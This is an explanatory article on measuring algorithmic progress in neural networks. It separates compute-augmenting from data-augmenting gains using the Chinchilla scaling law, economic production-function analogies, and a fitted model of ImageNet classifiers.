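# Compute-augmenting and data-augmenting algorithmic progress in neural networks

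## What it means for an algorithm to save compute or to save data

Algorithmic progress in machine learning means better methods for training neural networks, as distinct from more computing power or training data. A better method lets a network reach the same performance with less computation, less training data, or both. Researchers usually express the gain as the factor by which computation or data would have to increase for the old method to match the new one. They call progress *compute-augmenting* when it acts like extra computation and *data-augmenting* when it acts like extra data.

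For most of the field's recent history, it made little difference whether an algorithmic improvement saved compute or data, because anyone who could afford more compute could also find more data to train on. The distinction matters a good deal once data runs short.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

A neural network is a mathematical function with N adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets their values. A language model trains on text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the geometric mean of those probabilities is about 13.5 percent.

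The quantity of training data, D, can mean the tokens processed or the distinct tokens among them. The two counts agree when training runs for a single epoch, which is one pass over the data. But developers often repeat their best sources and only sample the rest. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind built in 2022, processed 1.4 trillion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that training made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia, 1.24 over a large collection of web pages, and only 0.13 of a pass over the code from GitHub. By those figures, roughly a tenth of the tokens were repeats.

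Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a language model a good shortcut is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where D counts every token processed. The 6 comes from simple bookkeeping. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, or 4N. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the shortcut with a fuller count for models from 73 million to 1.6 billion parameters and found the fuller count at most 10 percent higher. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, so its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

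### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from the inputs. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The first term, E, is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite network, since N parameters have limited capacity even with perfect training. The third is the penalty for finite data, since the network trains on a limited sample of text for a limited number of steps. The last two terms make up the reducible loss. A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as the network and the dataset grow, respectively.

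The coefficients most commonly used today come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and refitted the equation. The refit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The original fit was wrong because the fitting software stopped too early, and rounding in the printed paper added to the error. The new exponents have standard errors of about 0.02, but the prefactors are much less certain (the standard error for B is 1,293).

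With the corrected coefficients, Chinchilla has a parameter penalty of 0.082 and a data penalty of 0.075, for a loss of about 1.97. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about the same training compute, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Its parameter penalty is smaller, at 0.050, but its data penalty is 0.132, for a loss of 2.00. Although the two losses differ only slightly, Hoffmann and colleagues measured 67.6 percent for Chinchilla and 60.0 percent for Gopher on MMLU, a large set of exam-like questions.

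Gopher had too many parameters and too little data for its compute. Because C depends on the product of N and D, a trainer can add one percent to N and take one percent from D without using more compute. The split is best when no such swap lowers the loss, which happens when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. Both sides are about 0.028 for Chinchilla, but they are 0.018 and 0.048 for Gopher, so a one percent increase in data would have lowered Gopher's loss nearly three times as much as a one percent increase in parameters.

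Since α and β are close, the best N and D grow at nearly the same rate as compute rises, and the ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter. The original coefficients implied a ratio of about 70, which contradicted how DeepMind had trained Chinchilla, and the refit removed the contradiction. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, later found that the parameter counts behind the original study were ambiguous by up to 15.2 percent. They refitted the law under three interpretations of those counts, and the ratio stayed at about 20 each time.

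If N and D grow in proportion, each grows roughly as the square root of compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute at about five times a year for the most compute-intensive models, and the growth of datasets at about two and a half times. The square root of five is about 2.2, so on these averages, at least, data has kept pace with the growth the law implies.

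That arrangement depends on a supply of new text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, restate the law with D as fresh tokens, each seen once, and point out that it assumes such tokens are freely available. They consider this assumption increasingly inaccurate because compute is growing faster than high-quality data. Repeating old text helps, but in their experiments a repeated token was generally worth less than a fresh one, and the benefit levelled off with more repetition. In the equation, a fixed D leaves a fixed data penalty that no increase in N can remove.

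### Effective compute and the AlexNet estimate

Effective compute, the usual way to put algorithms and hardware on one scale, is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the operations, each operation counts for three. A newsletter essay from the research institute Epoch AI uses this definition, and its best guess for the current gain is about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The essay also notes that this is a simplification, because it treats the gain as the same at every scale of training.

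The best-known early estimate comes from Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They measured how much computation later networks needed to match AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet sorts ImageNet photographs into categories, and in their version the right category was among its top five guesses 79.1 percent of the time. They trained later networks, mostly from public re-implementations, and counted the operations each needed to reach that score by multiplying operations per image, images per epoch and number of epochs. By 2019 the number of operations needed had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. The original Moore's law trend in hardware would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

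Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute in the largest training runs grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, multiplying a 300,000-fold increase in compute by a 25-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency. They called this part of their work more speculative. Their definition imagines "scaling up" the models of 2012 until they match those of 2018, with more compute, more parameters, some tuning, and whatever additional data the larger models require. The conversion therefore assumes that extra data is available. If it were not, the older method could not catch up in the way the definition supposes, and the multiplier could not be read as the extra compute needed to match the newer models.

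Their factor of 44 also combines two different savings, which they separate for the networks that held the efficiency record in turn. Each figure is a reduction relative to AlexNet:

| Network | Total compute | Operations per epoch | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | 2.0 | 22 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 1.35 | 8.2 |
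| GoogLeNet | 4.3 | 0.38 | 11 |

GoogLeNet used about 2.6 times as much compute per epoch as AlexNet, and used less compute overall only because it needed so few epochs. The two ShuffleNets got more of their advantage from operations that need little compute. Total compute alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

Hernandez and Brown describe the saving in epochs as data efficiency, which is fair if data means images processed. EfficientNet-b0 needed about 4 epochs to match AlexNet, which had taken 90, but it still learned from the whole collection of photographs. Fewer passes over the same images certainly save compute. Because the size of the collection never changed, the experiment does not show whether the network could also have managed with fewer distinct images, the question that matters when data is scarce.

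The total also depends somewhat on how the networks are trained and which target is chosen. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 epochs, and if training had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. Smoothing changes in the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, often raised the measured efficiency of a newer network by a factor of two to four. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, object more broadly that the choice of target can shift the estimated pace of progress by around a factor of ten. Old networks can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, which makes progress look slow, but they might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one. Hernandez and Brown had checked only one harder target, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, and got a halving time of 17 months, which is reassuring.

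### Labour, machines and the direction of progress

Economists met the same problem long before, with labour and machinery in place of data and compute. They describe production by a production function, Y = F(K, L), which gives output Y from capital K (the machines) and labour L. (In this formula L is labour and has nothing to do with loss.) Groth (2016), in *Lecture Notes in Economic Growth*, sets out the standard way of adding technical change, which economists call factor-augmenting:

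Y = F(aK, bL)

Here a is the efficiency of machines and b is the efficiency of labour. Doubling b has the same effect on output as doubling the number of workers.

Progress is Hicks-neutral if it raises output in the same proportion whatever the mix of machines and workers. It is Harrod-neutral, or labour-augmenting, if only b rises, and Solow-neutral, or capital-augmenting, if only a rises.

Take a workshop that makes chairs. It has 12 machines and 40 workers. Each machine needs four people and turns out 10 chairs a day, so ten machines run, two stand idle, and the day's output is 100 chairs. Now suppose one of these improvements arrives:

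- A better floor plan raises output by 10 percent for any mix of people and machines. This is Hicks-neutral, and the workshop makes 110 chairs.
- Better training lets 40 workers do the work of 44. This is Harrod-neutral. An eleventh machine starts up, and output is again 110.
- A redesign makes the 12 machines equivalent to 13.2 of the old kind. This is Solow-neutral. Output stays at 100, because the workshop was short of people and already had more machine capacity than it could use.

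Each improvement is 10 percent, but the last is worthless to this workshop. If the workshop had 10 machines and 60 workers, the training would be worthless instead. The example is extreme because machines cannot replace workers at all. The Cobb-Douglas function, which is common in textbooks, allows some substitution. In it, output is a product of powers of K and L. Groth notes that progress in this function satisfies all three definitions at once. A better machine and a better worker then have the same kind of effect at every mix of inputs, so there is no fact about which of them improved. How much the direction of progress matters depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution.

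Groth adds two warnings that also apply to neural networks. First, the labels describe the form of a gain, not its source, so a new machine may well show up as labour-augmenting progress. Second, "labour-saving" is a misleading synonym for "labour-augmenting". If machines and workers can replace each other, which they can't in this workshop, a firm can keep its whole workforce and use the gain to make the same output with fewer machines.

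Progress can also augment more than one factor. Growth models usually assume that it augments only labour, since this fits a long record of rising wages and steady interest rates. Acemoglu (2000), in *Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change*, saw no obvious reason why this should be so and built a model in which profit-seeking firms choose which factor to augment. In his model, progress is labour-augmenting in the long run but often augments capital along the way.

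### The same idea for parameters and data

In the Chinchilla law the inputs are parameters and data, and the multipliers go in the same places:

L = E + A/(aN)^α + B/(bD)^β

A gain in a is parameter-augmenting, meaning that the network performs as if it had a times as many parameters. A gain in b is data-augmenting. Erdil and Besiroglu use compute and data as the inputs, so they have compute-augmenting progress in place of this equation's parameter-augmenting progress. In both cases, the channel of a gain is the input whose effective quantity it multiplies.

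In a fitted law, multiplying N by a is the same as dividing A by a^α. When Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately multiplied all the parameter counts by a constant, the fitted value of A changed but the exponent barely did. Doubling a cuts the parameter penalty by about 21 percent, and doubling b cuts the data penalty by about 22 percent. Progress is Hicks-neutral when a^α equals b^β, meaning that both terms of the reducible loss shrink by the same proportion. With the corrected exponents, neutral progress that doubles a multiplies b by about 1.93.

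Groth's warning about synonyms applies here, because a measured saving in compute is not enough to tell whether progress was compute-augmenting or data-augmenting. If b doubles and the trainer keeps all 1.4 trillion of Chinchilla's tokens, the scaling law predicts that a network of about 41 billion parameters would match the loss of the 70-billion-parameter original, with about 42 percent less training compute. This gain is purely data-augmenting, yet it saves only compute.

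Two training recipes could each reach Chinchilla's loss with half of its compute. One halves the parameters to 35 billion and trains on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The other keeps the 70 billion parameters and trains on only 700 billion tokens. An estimate in the style of Hernandez and Brown would be a factor of 2 for both. That estimate doesn't show which recipe would be worth more, or by how much, to a laboratory that has ten times Chinchilla's compute but only 1.4 trillion tokens and cannot get more text.

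## Choosing the equation and the place where the gain enters

Ranking the two recipes for a laboratory short of text requires an equation in which a and b appear separately. The choice of equation also affects how fast progress seems to be. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that existing estimates rest on doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of them could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

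### The augmented scaling law

With both multipliers in place, the Chinchilla law is

L = E + A/(aN)^α + B/(bD)^β

The constants E, A, B, α and β are fixed, and progress changes only a and b. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) use a version in which both multipliers grow exponentially with time. They estimate how fast each penalty shrinks per year and divide by that penalty's exponent to get the growth rate of its multiplier. If α is 0.35 and better methods shrink the parameter penalty by 3.5 percent a year, they raise effective parameters, aN, by 10 percent a year. If α were half as large, the same shrinkage would imply 20 percent growth, so an error in the exponent causes an error in the estimated rate of progress.

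Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, gives a statistical reason why more compute helps only if data is abundant. More compute makes it possible to train a more complex model, but a complex model trained on too little data overfits to chance patterns.

The law also predicts a loss for any pair of N and D. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the two other methods Hoffmann and colleagues used to estimate how to scale a model apply only to networks that split compute optimally between N and D. Those methods therefore don't cover a laboratory that has run out of text, because it cannot choose that split.

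### How easily parameters and tokens replace each other

Suppose that α and β are equal, which is nearly true of the corrected coefficients. Call the reducible loss R, and raise it to the power −1/α:

R^(−1/α) = [A × (aN)^(−α) + B × (bD)^(−α)]^(−1/α)

This quantity rises as the loss falls, so it can serve as output. The right-hand side is a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. According to *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), Solow introduced this form in 1956. The transformation does not change the elasticity, because any two pairs of N and D with the same loss also have the same output.

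The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in the ratio of tokens to parameters, D/N, for a one percent change in the exchange rate between them. The exchange rate is the number of tokens needed to make up for removing one parameter. It equals the slope of the loss in N divided by its slope in D, which is a constant times (D/N)^(1+α). A one percent rise in D/N therefore raises the exchange rate by 1 + α percent, so the elasticity is 1/(1 + α).

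Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, derive this result and also the general one for unequal exponents. Writing p for the parameter penalty and q for the data penalty, their general formula becomes

elasticity = (αp + βq) / (α(1 + β)p + β(1 + α)q)

They then take the average of Hoffmann and colleagues' original exponents, 0.312, and get an elasticity of about 0.76. Averaging may look like a shortcut, but it is exact when compute is split in the best way. There αp equals βq, and the formula reduces to 1/(1 + (α + β)/2). The corrected exponents give 0.74, and the value stays between 0.73 and 0.74 however lopsided the network is. (This has nothing to do with the elasticity between research compute and human researchers that *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates.)

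An elasticity below 1 makes parameters and data complements: each is worth more when there is plenty of the other. Hao and Merrill go further and treat them as perfect complements, with quality equal to

min{a × N^α, b × D^β}

Economists call this a Leontief function. The chair workshop, where machines stood idle for lack of people, was an example. Hao and Merrill put a and b outside the powers, so their a and b correspond to a^α and b^β in the augmented law.

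The Leontief function makes their algebra manageable, and they consider it a quite reasonable approximation. But it is a rather strong assumption for a laboratory that can increase only one input. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, doubling Chinchilla's parameters alone would lower its loss by 0.017, about half the reduction from doubling both parameters and training data. Under the Leontief function, doubling the parameters alone would not lower the loss at all if Chinchilla's inputs were already balanced.

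### Unlimited data: only the product ab matters

Now let a trainer have a fixed amount of compute, C, and as much fresh text as the network can use. Write n = aN for effective parameters and d = bD for effective data. The loss is then

L = E + A/n^α + B/d^β

and since C = 6ND, the two effective quantities satisfy

n × d = ab × N × D = abC/6

The multipliers a and b now appear only in the constraint, as the product ab, so the lowest loss can depend on them only through that product.

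The minimum itself takes a few more lines. Call abC/6 K, and replace d with K/n. The reducible loss becomes A × n^(−α) + B × K^(−β) × n^β. Setting its derivative to zero gives

n = G × K^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

and d is K/n. At this point the data penalty is α/β times the parameter penalty, so

lowest L = E + (1 + α/β) × A × G^(−α) × (abC/6)^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the corrected coefficients, the last exponent is −0.178. Doubling the compute C lowers the reducible loss by about 12 percent, and so does doubling a or b. This justifies calling abC effective compute, and it is why Ho and colleagues can add the growth rates of the two channels to get that of effective compute. If effective parameters and effective data each double every 16 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

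What the split between a and b does change is the shape of the best network. Dividing d/b by n/a gives

D/N = (a/b) × G^(−2) × (abC/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

When α = β, the last factor is 1 and G^(−2) is (B/A)^(1/α), which leaves

D/N = (a/b) × (B/A)^(1/α)

The best number of tokens per parameter is proportional to a/b. The table applies this to Chinchilla, using the corrected, slightly unequal exponents and treating its nearly optimal split as exactly optimal. Training compute is the same in every row.

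| Gain | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.97 |
| a = 4 | 36 billion | 2.75 trillion | 77 | 1.94 |
| a = 2, b = 2 | 71 billion | 1.38 trillion | 19 | 1.94 |
| b = 4 | 142 billion | 0.69 trillion | 5 | 1.94 |

Parameter-augmenting progress makes the best network smaller, because each parameter is now as effective as four were before, and the trainer does better to use some of the freed compute for more tokens. Rebalancing lowers the loss only slightly, though. A trainer who kept Chinchilla's original N and D would still reach a loss of about 1.94 in all three cases, with a difference only in the third decimal place.

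In principle, then, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is evidence about the split. Besiroglu and colleagues mention that Bi and colleagues (2024) found this ratio to be lower with higher-quality data, which is what a rise in b would produce. The ratios developers use are weaker evidence, because a company that expects many users has a reason to train a smaller network on more text than the formula recommends. The extra training happens only once, and the smaller network is cheaper to run for every answer.

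### Fixed data: only b lowers the floor

A fixed D leaves a fixed data penalty, so for any N and any a,

L > E + B/(bD)^β

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the loss. Raising a has the same effect as adding parameters, which is to bring the loss closer to this bound, and only raising b lowers the bound itself.

This settles the question about the laboratory with ten times Chinchilla's compute and only 1.4 trillion tokens. If it passes over the text once, it can spend the compute only on a larger network, of 700 billion parameters. The recipe that halved Chinchilla's parameters has a = 2, and the recipe that halved its tokens has b = 2. The corrected law gives these losses for several compute budgets:

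| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Old method | a = 2 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.974 | 1.956 | 1.957 |
| 10 | 1.929 | 1.921 | 1.912 |
| 100 | 1.909 | 1.905 | 1.892 |
| Unlimited | 1.892 | 1.892 | 1.876 |

At Chinchilla's own scale, the recipes are practically equal. At ten times the compute, b = 2 lowers the loss about twice as much as a = 2. The gap is wider when measured in equivalent compute. With data fixed, a = 2 is always equivalent to doubling the compute, but the old method would need about six times the laboratory's compute to match b = 2 at this scale. From roughly 90 times Chinchilla's compute upwards, the old method could not match b = 2 with any amount of compute, because b = 2 already takes the loss below the lowest value the old method can reach on the same data. These thresholds are more illustrative than exact because the data prefactor B is uncertain, but the ordering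 follows from the equation.

A laboratory short of text could make more than one pass over it. Qin and colleagues extend the law to allow for repeated, paraphrased and synthetic tokens. They replace D in the data penalty with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of extra tokens and η, between 0 and 1, is the value of an extra token relative to a fresh one. In the notation used here, b = 1 + ηD′/D.

Raising b this way takes more compute, since the network has to process the extra tokens. If a second pass over the text had η = 0.8, it would give b = 1.8 and double the training compute for a network of the same size. Adding tokens also can't raise b without limit, because η depends on the size of the network and on how many extra tokens there already are. Qin and colleagues define the true floor for a fixed collection of text as the lowest loss attainable when unlimited compute is used on such tokens.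 This floor is at or below the one-pass floor, and a better way of producing or using the extra tokens would lower it.

### Equations in which the channels merge

The results so far depend on the plus sign between the two penalties. Suppose instead that the reducible loss follows a Cobb-Douglas function, in which the inputs multiply:

L = E + K/((aN)^α × (bD)^β) = E + (K/(a^α × b^β)) × 1/(N^α × D^β)

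K is now just a constant. The multipliers enter only as the product a^α × b^β, so no number of training runs can separate a from b, just as better machines could not be separated from better workers in the textbook case. This equation also has no data floor, so with D fixed, adding parameters drives the reducible loss to zero.

As α goes to zero, the elasticity 1/(1 + α) approaches 1, the elasticity of a Cobb-Douglas function. The augmented law therefore becomes harder to distinguish from Cobb-Douglas as its exponents shrink. If the fitted exponents are very small, a and b are likely to be hard to separate, even though the equation includes both.

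A compute-only equation goes one step further and drops N and D altogether:

L = E + A/(abC)^α

This is the Cobb-Douglas case with equal exponents. Ho and colleagues object that it makes a network with one parameter, trained on 10²⁴ tokens, as good as one with 10¹² parameters trained on 10¹² tokens. Nobody would build the former, but the ratio of parameters to data among the models they collected does vary over more than five orders of magnitude. (The compute-only equation also predicted those models' results far worse than its rivals.)

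The equation is still right only when data is unlimited and every trainer splits compute in the best way, because the formula for the lowest loss then has exactly this form. It fails for networks whose compute was split differently, either because their makers chose badly or because they had no more data.

Whether a better split of compute between network size and data counts as algorithmic progress depends on the equation. Gopher and Chinchilla can lie on the same scaling law, with the same a and b, and differ only in this split. Moving from Gopher's split to Chinchilla's is not progress in the augmented law, but it is in a compute-only equation, because the better split would have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute. Ho and colleagues make a similar calculation for the switch to Chinchilla's rule from the earlier rule of thumb, which favoured large networks and less data.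 They find that the switch reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 to 4, with larger reductions at larger scale.

Economic models often use the compute-only form because they need a single number for algorithms. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), capability depends on the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, so a one percent rise in either has the same effect. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measures how much faster people finish professional tasks with newer models. It attributes 56 percent of the reduction in time to compute and the remaining 44 percent to algorithms. This residual contains a, b, better data and anything else that changed, which according to the study includes what users had learned.

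Like the augmented law with constant multipliers, these models assume that a gain is the same size at every scale. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, uses effective compute but acknowledges that an innovation might cut the compute needed by a factor of two in a small network and ten in a huge one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides evidence that this matters. It attributes 88 percent of its extrapolated efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes whose value grows with compute: the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, and the rebalancing to Chinchilla's split.

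One way to represent a gain of this kind is as a change in an exponent. If a new method raises α from α₀ to α₁ and leaves A alone, the equivalent multiplier is

a = N^(α₁/α₀ − 1)

which grows with N. A rise from 0.34 to 0.35 is equivalent to a = 1.7 for a network of 70 million parameters and a = 2.1 for one of 70 billion. Ho and colleagues tried changing exponents and found that they contributed little in their data. But a single value of a, estimated mostly from small networks, could still be too low for large ones.

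### Assuming that progress is neutral

An analyst who cannot separate the channels may assume that progress favours neither. Ho and colleagues include such an equation among their candidates and call it Hicks-neutral. One factor, h, divides both penalties:

L = E + (1/h) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)

They describe this as the same degree of efficiency gain for parameters and data. The gain is the same when measured in loss, but the equivalent multipliers on parameters and data are a = h^(1/α) and b = h^(1/β), which differ unless α = β. With the corrected exponents, a gain that cuts the reducible loss by 10 percent multiplies effective parameters by 1.35 and effective data by 1.33. With the original exponents the factors are 1.36 and 1.45, so the correction reverses which of them is larger. With either set of exponents, the assumption fixes the split between parameters and data before the model is fitted,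 so the fit cannot be evidence for that split.

Hao and Merrill make a similar assumption when they compare their theory with actual spending. They assume that ab triples every year, to match an estimate of compute efficiency, and that a and b grow at the same rate. The equal growth matters a lot in their data-bound case, where the most profitable spending on training is proportional to (b/a)^(1/α), so it rises with data efficiency and falls with parameter efficiency. If a and b grow equally, the two effects cancel and algorithmic progress has no effect on this spending.

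The tripling is also a problem, because their a and b sit outside the powers. Tripling ab would therefore cut the compute needed for a given quality by a factor of 3^(1/α), which is about 39 at the value they use, α = 0.3. A threefold saving in compute requires ab to rise by only about 39 percent.

### Compute and data as the inputs

Not every augmented equation starts from parameters. Erdil and Besiroglu use training compute in place of N, because it fitted their data on image classifiers better. They model accuracy as the product of two S-shaped functions, one of effective compute and one of effective data. When both are close to 1, the error rate is approximately

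1 − accuracy ≈ A/(aC)^α + B/(bD)^β

This equation replaces N with C in the augmented law, which changes what a and b mean. When the equation uses N and D, a network of a given size that needs fewer tokens also needs less compute, because C = 6ND. When it uses C and D, data is a separate input, so doubling b halves the data needed without changing the compute needed.

For single-pass training, gains in parameters and data convert exactly into gains in compute and data. Suppose the augmented law holds, so that a new method with N parameters and D tokens matches the old method with aN parameters and bD tokens. The new run takes C = 6ND operations, and the old run takes 6 × aN × bD, or abC. The new method with compute C and D tokens therefore matches the old method with compute abC and bD tokens, so the compute-augmenting factor is ab and the data-augmenting factor is b.

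A purely parameter-augmenting gain of 2 is thus also a compute-augmenting gain of 2. A purely data-augmenting gain of 2 in the (N, D) equation, however, doubles both the compute and data factors in the (C, D) equation. An estimate that progress is mostly compute-augmenting therefore does not show that it is mostly parameter-augmenting, or vice versa. The two kinds of gain coincide when effective data is held fixed in single-pass training, because extra compute can then only go toward extra parameters.

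The additive equation in C and D is also not equivalent to the Chinchilla law. Substituting N = C/(6D) into the Chinchilla law turns the parameter penalty into A × (6D/C)^α, which rises with D because, at fixed compute, every extra token leaves less room for parameters. This gives the law a best ratio of data to parameters. Erdil and Besiroglu's equation has no such term, so more data always helps, even with compute fixed. They caution against using it where data far exceeds compute, since a network must perform at least some operations on each image it processes.

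Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, use the same inputs for language models and set the elasticity between compute and data at about 0.83. Both this figure and Hao and Merrill's 0.76 imply that the inputs are complements, but the two figures describe different pairs of inputs.

Treating compute as a separate input makes most sense when training passes over the same data many times. If D counts distinct examples, compute is then 6 × N × D × the number of epochs, so a trainer can increase compute by adding epochs, without a larger network or more data. Ho and colleagues count distinct tokens in their main analysis but still add the growth rates of a and b to get effective compute, which is correct as long as the number of epochs does not change.

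How data is counted made a large difference for image classifiers. Erdil and Besiroglu count distinct images, so training for fewer epochs, as EfficientNet-b0 does, is a compute-augmenting gain in their equation.

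## Fitting the model to image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu were the first to try to estimate the two channels separately. They fitted their equation to published image classifiers and concluded that better algorithms had mostly acted like extra compute.

### The networks and their compute

Erdil and Besiroglu used published results instead of retraining old networks as Hernandez and Brown had. For each network, they recorded the year, the number of distinct training images, the training compute and the top-1 accuracy (the share of ImageNet photographs for which the network's first guess is right).

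Erdil and Besiroglu extended a collection from *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), which covered 166 ImageNet classifiers from 127 papers, but only 62 with a usable count of operations. The extended set probably has 124 models, the figure Erdil and Besiroglu give. They took at most three of the top models from any paper. They left out re-implementations, because they found the reported accuracies unreliable, and networks designed by automated search, which probably scale differently.

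Few papers state the total compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it in one of two ways. The first is to count operations:

compute = operations per forward pass × 3 × images × epochs

The 3 has the same origin as the 6 in 6ND. The second way estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying training time, number of processors, peak speed and the share of peak speed the run achieved, which they often assumed to be 30 percent. According to Thompson and colleagues, AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors. Its estimated compute is 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, so each processor averaged about 500 billion operations a second.

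If all these estimates were too high by the same factor, the constant in the equation would absorb the error. Random errors do more harm because they make compute seem to affect accuracy less than it does. This tends to make algorithmic progress look faster when the analyst converts it into equivalent compute.

### Accuracy as a product of two curves

Let t be the number of years since 2012, and measure compute and data as multiples of AlexNet's (4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations and 1.28 million images). The equation is

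accuracy = σ(c) × σ(d)

c = α₁ + α_year × t + α_compute × ln(compute)

d = β₁ + β_year × t + β_data × ln(data)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model uses time as a proxy for algorithmic progress. Each year of progress adds α_year to the compute score c, holding compute fixed, and β_year to the data score d, holding the number of images fixed.

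The fitted constants are α₁ = 0.889 and β₁ = 1.783. For AlexNet, t and both logarithms are zero, so the predicted accuracy is

σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856 = 0.607

AlexNet's actual score was about 63 percent. The model includes a noise term of nearly three percentage points at this level, so the gap between the predicted and actual scores is ordinary.

Each factor also sets a ceiling on accuracy. With the methods of 2012, AlexNet's images and unlimited compute, σ(c) approaches 1 and accuracy approaches 85.6 percent. With the same methods, AlexNet's compute and unlimited images, accuracy approaches only 70.9 percent. Ten years of fitted progress raise this compute-limited ceiling from 70.9 to 92.3 percent, but raise the data-limited ceiling only from 85.6 to 87.8 percent. The data-limited ceiling corresponds to the data floor in the Chinchilla law, and only β_year or more images can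 change it.

This ceiling helps explain why the estimated halving time depends so much on the accuracy target. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed halves every 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy, 6.7 months for 80 percent, 5.4 months for 84 percent, and 0.67 months for 88 percent. Almost all of the tenfold range comes from the last target. On ImageNet's images alone, the fitted ceiling reaches 88 percent only around 2023, and until then no amount of compute is enough. When the ceiling is just above the target, a tiny rise in it greatly reduces the compute needed. The short halving time at 88 percent therefore depends heavily on β_year, the least certain trend in the model.

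### Priors and resampling

The dataset is small for an equation with seven unknowns (the six coefficients and the size of the noise). Plain maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed accuracies most probable, gave unrealistic data coefficients in about 5 percent of resampled datasets. Erdil and Besiroglu so added a prior for each unknown, a bell curve centred on zero that penalises large values. Its variance is 1 for the constants and 0.09 for the four slopes. (Their text and equation disagree about which prior is wider.) They chose the widths by leaving out one network at a time and checking how well the model predicted it.

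The penalty on a slope x is x²/0.18, in units of log-likelihood. Raising β_year from 0.019 to 0.1 would add only about 0.05 units to the penalty, so the prior is too weak to override clear evidence. It noticeably affects the estimates only where very different coefficients fit the observations almost equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu say this is true of the data-scaling coefficients, where a prior centred on zero pulls the estimates towards no effect.

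The uncertainty estimates come from the spread of results across 100 bootstrap refits of the model. Each refit uses a new set of networks, drawn at random with replacement from the original set and equal to it in size. With so few refits, only two or three determine each end of a 95 percent interval, so the ends are rough. The likelihood also has several peaks of similar height, and 2 to 5 percent of the refits, depending on the model, reached a different peak.

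| Coefficient | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| α_year | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| α_compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| β_year | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
| β_data | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

Erdil and Besiroglu label these intervals 95 percent in one place and 90 percent in another.

### From coefficients to doubling times

Doubling a network's physical compute adds α_compute × ln 2 to its compute score, which is 0.154 × 0.693 = 0.107. A year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159, so it matches a doubling of compute in 0.107/0.159 = 0.67 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu report a mean of 8.95 months over their bootstrap samples, with a 95 percent interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. The mean is probably longer than the eight-month estimate because a few samples with slow progress have very long doubling times.

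They also express the result as a growth rate, α_year/α_compute, of 101 percent a year (25 to 215). This rate is logarithmic, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^1.01, or about 2.7, each year, rather than doubling as it would with an ordinary 101 percent increase. The ends of the interval correspond to yearly factors of 1.3 and 8.6.

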